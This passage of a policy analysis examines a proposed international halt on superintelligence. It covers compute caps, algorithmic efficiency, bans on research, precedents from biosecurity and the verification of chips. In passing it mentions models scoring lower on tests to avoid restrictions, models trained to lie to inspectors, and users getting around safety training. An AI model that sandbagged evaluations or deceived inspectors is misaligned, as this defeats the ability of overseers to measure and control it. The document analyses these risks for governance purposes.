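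*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a simpler version two years earlier. It sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and starts regulation at 10^21. States would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the ceiling, which Miotti expected them to lower as methods improved. The treaty also bans possessing or using any system above the ceiling, so by mid-2025 it would have outlawed the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues would leave in use.

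Miotti's treaty relies on lowering the ceiling rather than banning research. An international agency would study very powerful systems and decide when to lift the ban on them, once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build them safely. The agency would therefore judge its own work. Scher and colleagues separate the two jobs, at least until the halt ends.

### How quickly the limit wears out

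If training methods keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train would take 3.7 × 10^22 three years later, and 16 H100s could train it in about 67 days instead of five years. To give the same protection, the hardware limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. In the third year, a single H100 would exceed the limit.

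The threefold figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about sixfold a year to less than twofold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

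Newer estimates disagree even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size with a fixed amount of data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the rate is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the model that reached each score on a capability index with the least training.

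The table applies these rates to a model that originally took 10^24 FLOP.

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until it needs only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^23 | 14 months | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 2 days | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 12 minutes | 1.1 |

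The last column gives the time until anyone could train such a model without telling the authorities. It ranges from almost ten years to just over one, so governments would choose a limit without knowing even roughly how long it would last.

The twelve-minute figure is too uncertain to take literally. A reader who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong thought that 60-fold was too high but that threefold was too low, since the older method leaves out distillation and post-training. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach isolates better algorithms, whereas MIRI's method captures anything that makes a model cheaper to train, including better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of the gains. The broader measure is more relevant to a treaty, because someone violating it can use better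 data too.

The broader measure may still overstate the danger during a halt. Much of the efficiency of small models comes from distillation, which cannot take them past the best existing model. Catching up therefore does little harm unless that model is unsafe, in which case it puts a dangerous ability on hardware that nobody monitors.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a model relate all the words in a passage at once, whereas the older LSTM design read them in order. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this change cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery three years into the agreement would shorten the 67 days on 16 chips to about nine. If efficiency improved steadily, officials would see the limit becoming less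 effective and could lower it in time, but a jump might give them no warning.

Jumps may account for most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could measure, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped large training runs more than small ones. This is encouraging for a cap on computing, because part of what looked like steady improvement in methods may have come from training runs getting larger, which the cap would stop.

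However, the discoveries themselves do not need large runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of these improvements with no more than eight H100s, half the number the agreement would leave unmonitored. Barnett concludes that a cap alone is unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods. This is why the agreement also restricts research.

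The same cap also constrains some developers more than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' private techniques can change the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61. In the extreme case, one company would need 10^24 FLOP to do what takes another 6 × 10^25. The paper also finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computing, while the computing needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. A cap should therefore slow progress at the frontier considerably but do much less to stop others from reproducing what the best models can already do.

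### "If implemented today"

In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". Their view depended on the models that existed that August, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They therefore thought it was enough to control training and let people run existing models. Once a model could cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well.

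One year of progress would not by itself have made the main limit useless. If training efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves about what required 3 × 10^24 a year earlier, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. If efficiency rises sixtyfold, the same run achieves what required 6 × 10^25, much closer to the largest runs of 2025. The limit would then have to start at about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to restrict capability equally, leaving hardly any room between it and the level at which approval becomes necessary.

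The more serious change is in which models the agreement would leave in use. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An agreement signed in 2025 would have left only weaker models in use, but one signed now would also leave Mythos and its successors in use unless negotiators made an exception.

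Evidence on AI research supports the same conclusion, though it is harder to interpret. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate is the clearest sign that models now help to build their successors. The estimate covers only one company, and people still choose what to investigate. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. But if AI doubled the speed at which training methods improve everywhere, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the computing needed for training would fall a hundredfold in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

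Whether existing models have crossed the limit depends on how it is defined. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. In August, Barnett still considered existing models outside this definition and would have let people run them. A model that helps to double a leading company's pace seems close to providing substantial help, and the definition does not require it to do all the development itself.

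If such models exist, the limit of 16 chips is too high. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so they would just fit on the largest clusters the agreement would leave unmonitored, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A cluster that small could do only a tiny fraction of the work of a company's research models, and today's open models may not be good enough at research to matter. But the hardware limit would not stop someone from running a better model that leaked or that its developer published.

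Even if a government deleted the dangerous models, the developer and its data centres would have to be monitored indefinitely. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and Barnett knows of no way for a government to prove to its rivals that it has destroyed every copy.

The original claim therefore probably no longer holds for the agreement as Scher and colleagues wrote it. A version that also controlled the use of the strongest models might still work while only a few companies hold the weights. It would need more inspectors, and it would become less likely to work each time someone published or stole a model that can do useful AI research.

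### Computing, ability or use

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by limiting what models can do or how people use them, instead of how much computing went into them, though each kind of limit fails in its own way. Miotti's 2023 treaty would let individual states add rules based on tests, model size or field of use.

Computing is the only one of these that officials can assess in advance, and they can identify a breach by arithmetic. But over time, the amount of computing becomes a less reliable measure of danger. The limit also misses gains in capability from running a finished model for longer, since the agreement counts only operations that change a model's weights.

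Tests of ability measure the danger directly, but only after someone has trained the model, when copies may already exist. Developers could test a model at intervals during training and stop when it approached the prohibited level, which would help if abilities emerged gradually and the tests were good enough to detect them. But Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Tests would be even less reliable if models scored lower when they expected high scores to bring restrictions. The agreement gives tests a smaller role. Officials examine models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to decide whether to move the limits.

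Limits on use would let people use a capable model for harmless work but forbid uses such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research. Many companies already watch for attempts to make such weapons with their models. Barnett describes two ways a treaty could enforce such limits. Inspectors could look for forbidden work on the chips, or check that the chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models is less intrusive because inspectors do not need to read what people ask. Either method would have to cover every cluster that could run a dangerous model, even small ones. AI research would also be hard to tell apart from ordinary programming.

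Governments can restrict use of a model quickly when one company holds the weights. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Miotti reports that this forced the company to disable them. No order could have disabled a model whose weights had been published.

A workable agreement would probably combine a limit on computing as the main rule, tests to adjust that limit, and controls on the use of the few models that are already too capable. The controls on use would be the most expensive part, and governments can keep them small only by stopping the training of such models early.

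### The case for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supported going ahead. More than 30,000 people signed within days, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which considers the ban futile and potentially dangerous. The signatories also included political opponents such as Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

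Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty and now heads the campaign group ControlAI, made a fuller case in the magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026. He argued that companies are improving AI much faster than anyone is learning to control it, and that a scientist who found a solution could not stop a less careful competitor. In his view, governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI still needs a large industry that they can observe. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the best chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them, and the data centres use as much power as small cities. Better algorithms and smaller chips could remove this advantage within a few years.

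Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government. Browne (2026), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, likewise thinks this shared interest could bring governments together at a time of upheaval. But governments share this interest only if they believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it may see it as the greatest prize in history, and will want evidence that it can't be controlled before giving it up.

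The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. Miotti points out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all acquired the bomb since then. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war. By that standard, a ban on superintelligence would have to work much better than the non-proliferation treaty has.

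### The objection that it is too early

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, thinks there is nothing yet to ban. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports the reasons he gave at an event in Seoul in October. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He said it does not understand the physical world and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what to do next, as people do. He also argued that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet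 aircraft.

The exceptions matter a great deal because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A model that was mediocre at everything else could still help produce a better one. LeCun also says developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but Scher and colleagues found in 2025 that users could get around such training fairly easily.

If LeCun is right that a new kind of system is necessary, stopping large language models would give up their benefits without preventing much. The new system might also need far less computing, so that a dangerous version could be developed without exceeding the limit on training. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not hold up against such an approach.

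The argument from gradual progress supports waiting only if governments can still act when the danger becomes clear. Barnett doubts they can. Nobody yet knows how many scattered chips are too many, or which model will be able to improve its successors, and better algorithms and released models are almost impossible to take back. Barnett recommends preparing for a halt without starting one, by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places and making developers report what their models can do. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts could accept this as an inexpensive precaution, though companies would bear some of the cost and governments would gain powers they might not give back.

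Another objection concerns civil liberties. At a November 2026 panel described in *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the sabotage-based deterrence plan, called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

That is an exaggeration for the agreement's first year, when it would cover data centres but not home computers. It becomes more accurate as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Scher and colleagues concede that if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They propose to avoid this by restricting research, which means monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of specialists so that governments never have a reason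 to monitor the whole population.

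## Restricting research, and what biology shows

A cap on training computing becomes less effective if training methods keep improving, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research too. They point out that today's models need far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

Arms control treaties have mostly covered weapons and materials. Biologists have more experience restricting research itself, though their restrictions have usually been shorter or narrower than those the draft proposes for AI.

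### What the draft would forbid

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
- ways to train a model across scattered sites, or to get around the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

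Chips are on the list because a data centre that uses more efficient chips needs less electricity and is easier to hide. New ways of making chips could also lead to factories that nobody is monitoring.

An international office would class restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "prohibited", which they would have to stop. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or supervise prohibited research. The rule is this broad because a company in one country could otherwise hire someone in a second to run chips in a third, and all three governments could deny responsibility. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general AI abilities.

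The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies went much further, restricting any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, even one that only made them cheaper to run, and all AI research outside machine learning. The newer draft allows a lot of harmless work, but officials would have to judge in advance whether a result will be "significant", which is hard. The transformer, the biggest advance of the past decade, first appeared in a paper about machine translation, which officials might have allowed as a particular application.

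The list of approved techniques for medium-sized training runs provides a second check. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the training code, Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. But the list does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, where a developer could test new methods unobserved. It also does not cover better ways of running a finished model. The commentary on the draft says the ban would need to include these, although the four categories do not name them.

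Alignment research is harder to regulate. The halt is supposed to last until researchers have solved alignment, but their work can also make models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and this technique also made chatbots much more useful as commercial products. The draft's article on research does not mention alignment, so the international office would have to decide which alignment research to allow.

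### Watching the researchers

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top developers have about 5,000 technical staff. The number of people critical to the work is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

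Broader groups are much larger than this one. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the most important hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the researchers is practical only while the critical skills remain rare.

Each government would create an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research and keep track of their jobs. Under the earlier draft, officials would also have tracked these people's whereabouts. Both countries would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

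A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. But few researchers would reveal their government's secret project in front of its officials. The draft therefore adds channels for anonymous reports, cancels any contract that forbids such reports, and promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues are unsure about paying whistleblowers, because governments might see it as paying their citizens to betray them.

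They also want to give researchers a reason not to join a covert project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. An AI halt would leave many highly paid specialists looking for jobs, and similar support might cost much less than tracking down those who disappeared.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large covert effort, but they admit the service might miss a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware.

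### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The pause was voluntary, but no one is known to have violated it.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. They still ruled out some experiments, including work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did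 not happen.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own work. It is good evidence for a short pause in a small academic field whose members expected to start again soon, but weaker evidence for a halt that could last decades. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, and self-restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved.

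### Smallpox in two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two years earlier, a medical photographer had died after catching the virus at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory was studying it. Dozens of laboratories had kept samples, which they destroyed or handed over under pressure from the WHO. Since 1984 only two sites have held the virus with its approval, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews the research. Member states have repeatedly postponed destroying the last stocks.

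This is restricted custody, in which two governments keep an existing capability on behalf of everyone else, much as the owners of a joint AI project would. No outbreak has come from either site. But in 2014, staff cleaning out a storeroom at a government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials, two of which contained live smallpox virus. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two official custodians.

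Guarding virus samples protects less as science advances, because people may become able to make the virus without them. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without a natural sample. Model weights would be even harder to confine to two sites, as smallpox stocks officially are, because they can be copied. Better training methods could also let outsiders build an equivalent model without stealing anything.

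### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It leaves the underlying science legal, because the same knowledge and equipment can be used to make vaccines. The treaty has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

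The Soviet Union helped launch the convention, and at about the same time it began expanding its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

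States spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. AI companies could make the same complaint about auditors in their laboratories.

The convention may have discouraged other states from building such weapons, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its founders. A ban on AI research would face a similar difficulty, since a forbidden experiment can look like ordinary programming. The Soviet case supports the draft's emphasis on whistleblowers, because a single defector revealed more than satellites had in fifteen years.

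### Gain-of-function research since 2014

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, usually to learn how it might evolve. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals one by one.

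The government changed course again in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced review with a ban on federal funding for research that could produce one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society. These outcomes include helping a pathogen spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an eradicated pathogen.

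Scientists must judge their own proposals and certify the result in writing. An independent board reviews borderline cases and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said needed no review. A researcher who gets a forbidden result by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report one can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The AI draft also calls for secure ways to report accidental discoveries, but a programmer can't unlearn a better algorithm the way a biologist can destroy a culture.

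Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) describes a policy that replaces a list of pathogens with a test based on consequences. The test should catch dangers that no list anticipated. But according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording could be too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

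The American Society for Microbiology also objects, warning that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training.

The policy works by withholding money, so it does not reach companies that pay for their own experiments. Officials are still considering how to regulate private research and say that stopping it would require new laws. Companies do most frontier AI research, so an AI restriction that relied on public grants would miss most of it. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, the kind that an AI agreement would have to control.

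These American limits have restrained some laboratories for years at a time, but the rules have changed with each administration's view of the risk. None of the limits applied to other countries' own research. Because no one knows which experiments would have caused an accident, the record can't show how much the limits reduced the risk.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, and immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might fail to stop it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned of these dangers in *Science* and called on others not to create such organisms. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been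 working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

Here the aim is prevention before the capability exists. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, experts think it would take 10 to 30 years to create a mirror organism, and no group is known for trying. Support for restraint has spread since the warning:

- Participants at a 2025 conference marking the legacy of Asilomar urged scientists not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.
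- Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested beginning with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a panel that is now drafting policy, with leaders from the United States, South Africa, the European Research Council and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. By September no government had banned the research by law.

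Scientists still disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror organism. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins. Some researchers want one for making drugs, while others think it would bring a mirror organism too close. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company working on mirror molecules and helped write a later warning, argues against drawing the line just before the disaster, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. Scher and colleagues set their training limits low for the same reason. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers a few clear and narrow red lines to a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

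The biochemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He says that mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on the bacteria. Even if he is right, a ban would do little harm, because hardly anyone has a use for them.

The restraint on creating mirror life is the closest match to a ban on superintelligence, but it is untested. Nobody could make a mirror organism today, so the fact that nobody has made one is weak evidence of whether people will heed the warnings when it becomes easy.

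### How AI compares

| Case | Aim | People able to do the work | Commercial value | Visible traces | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A pause until safety rules exist | A small academic field | Low in 1974, high soon after | Mostly publications | Mixed |
| Smallpox | Restricted custody | Staff at two approved sites | Very low | Few, since vials are easy to hide | Nearly universal |
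| Biological weapons | No weapons, but legal science | Tens of thousands in the Soviet programme | High for the legal science | Few, since vaccine plants look similar | Strong in public |
| Gain-of-function | No public money for the riskiest work | Specialised laboratories | Low | Grants and publications | Divided |
| Mirror life | Prevention before it exists | Few groups | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Publications, and perhaps the organisms | Broad, with some dissent |
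| Advanced AI | Prevention before it exists | Thousands to tens of thousands | Enormous | Large data centres, but not small experiments | Divided |

Commercial value is probably the most important difference. The United Nations University describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Oehm thinks this makes the debate easier than for most technologies, because scientists can keep the useful molecules and give up the dangerous bacteria. AI companies cannot separate useful from dangerous work this way, because a method that makes a model better at writing software for customers also makes it better at AI research. The ban would therefore stop them from improving the product they sell.

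The number of researchers matters less than it seems. The Soviet program Biopreparat hid tens of thousands of people, while a few hundred AI specialists whose names and careers are well known might be easier to follow. But those specialists work for rival companies, mostly in two rival countries. They also don't depend on a shared funder, as biologists largely did in 1975.

Restrictions on large AI projects are easier to monitor than restrictions on biology, because a giant data centre is much easier to spot than a laboratory freezer. Restrictions on AI research don't have this advantage, since researchers could have developed many past improvements on eight chips or fewer. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which could make biology easier to monitor in one respect. An algorithm leaves no comparable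 trace until someone uses it to train a model.

AI most lacks agreement about the danger. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thought mirror life was a very bad idea. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon, let alone whether it would be uncontrollable. The mirror-life warning was persuasive partly because people who might have built the organisms signed it. A similar statement from the leading AI researchers in the United States and China would probably do more for a research ban than any precedent from biology.

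### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers help expose covert research because research has needed people, and people talk, change jobs and have second thoughts. If AI systems do most of the work, a covert project needs fewer people. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% a year for a project with 200 members, but about 10% for one with ten people directing AI systems.

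The Soviet record suggests that even 1% is much too high for a closed state. If an average of 20,000 people worked in the weapons programme for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, the West got one senior defector per 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a 200-person project would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure each year. The comparison is rough, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel, many knew only a small part of the programme, and AI researchers might be more afraid of what they were building. Still, offers of asylum would have to raise the rate enormously before governments could rely on them.

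Interviews could still reveal whether a well-known expert had left to work at a secret site and who had access to the strongest models. But inspectors would also need to ask people what they have had models do, as well as what they have worked on themselves, because a programmer with an ordinary job might let a model run experiments overnight. Some interviewees could honestly deny knowing about a new training method if a model had found it and nobody had studied how it worked.

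Inspectors could check answers against records of how people used the models, at least in data centres they monitor. They could also question the models, but an owner with something to hide could delete a model's records or train it to lie. The approved list of techniques would remain more useful, because it applies to the training code whether a person or a model invented the method. Once models can do much of the research, verification has to rely less on monitoring people and more on monitoring computers, and the small number of human experts becomes less reassuring.

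### Scientific freedom

A ban on publishing and teaching ideas restricts freedom much more than a limit on the size of data centres. Someone could go to prison for explaining a piece of mathematics. The ban would also discourage legal work, as critics of the pathogen policy fear, because a cautious university may drop any project close to what is banned. A government could also use its register of researchers to watch or punish people for other reasons.

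American law has not settled the issue. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. Until 1996 the government also treated strong encryption as a weapon under export rules. A federal judge ruled that year that source code is speech, and the government later relaxed most of the controls. Encryption is an awkward precedent for the draft because knowledge of it spread despite the controls and online commerce came to depend on it.

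Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. They argue that it is needed to keep the limit on computing effective without monitoring everyone's computers, and suggest multilateral control, tightly defined powers and openness as safeguards against abuse. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

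Their reply is persuasive only if the danger is as great as they believe and the ban works. If a state could continue in secret, the ban would hold back open research while the covert project went ahead, and fewer outside scientists would know enough to recognise what the state was doing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely would have little reason to accept either the censorship or the monitoring.

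Clearer rules would reduce the harm to legal research. The draft lets researchers ask the international office whether their work is allowed, but sets no deadline for an answer. Under the American pathogen policy, the review board is expected to decide within 90 days where practicable. An AI agreement could go further and let research proceed if the office doesn't answer within a fixed period, at least when the research needs little computing. However, inspectors would find this kind of research the hardest to stop if they later changed their minds.

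## Verifying chips and computing

Even if AI systems take over most of the research, they will still need computers that inspectors can watch. The large sites that frontier AI depends on are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or oversized data centres. A country can gather intelligence alone, but it needs the other side's permission to send inspectors, and an agreement about hardware before it can rely on checks built into chips.

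The checks cover each stage from a chip's manufacture to the work it does. Gaps at the early stages matter most, because even excellent monitoring inside a data centre cannot detect chips kept elsewhere. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research has this weakness, since someone can do the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

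### Counting chips at the factory

Few companies design AI chips, and few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Inspectors at the factories could record every chip's serial number and the licensed buyer who received it. They could then compare the total number of chips with sales of high-bandwidth memory, which the leading AI chips need and which comes mostly from three companies.

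This would prove how many new chips exist and where each one first went, but not what happened to it later. It would also reveal how much each factory produces and how many of its chips are faulty. Companies guard these figures, and China might not want the United States to know how close it is to managing without foreign suppliers.

Factory checks need little new technology. If a chip leaves a factory unrecorded, someone will have to find it later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, lists supply chain tracking among the measures that governments must start early.

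Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. A narrow definition would miss graphics cards that people can use for AI, while a broad one would cover millions of ordinary computers. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

### Finding the chips already sold

To find existing chips, inspectors would start with the sales records of manufacturers and cloud companies, then visit the buyers. Plan A's forecasters expect this to find 98.5% of the chips. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes the plan's modelling of covert projects as a current best guess and asks others to improve on it.

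American export controls show how hard chips are to track when their owners do not cooperate. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in a working paper, announced in CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a more recent estimate from analysts of up to 1.5 million chips in total. If estimates for one country differ this much, a claim to have found 98.5% of the world's chips would be hard to confirm.

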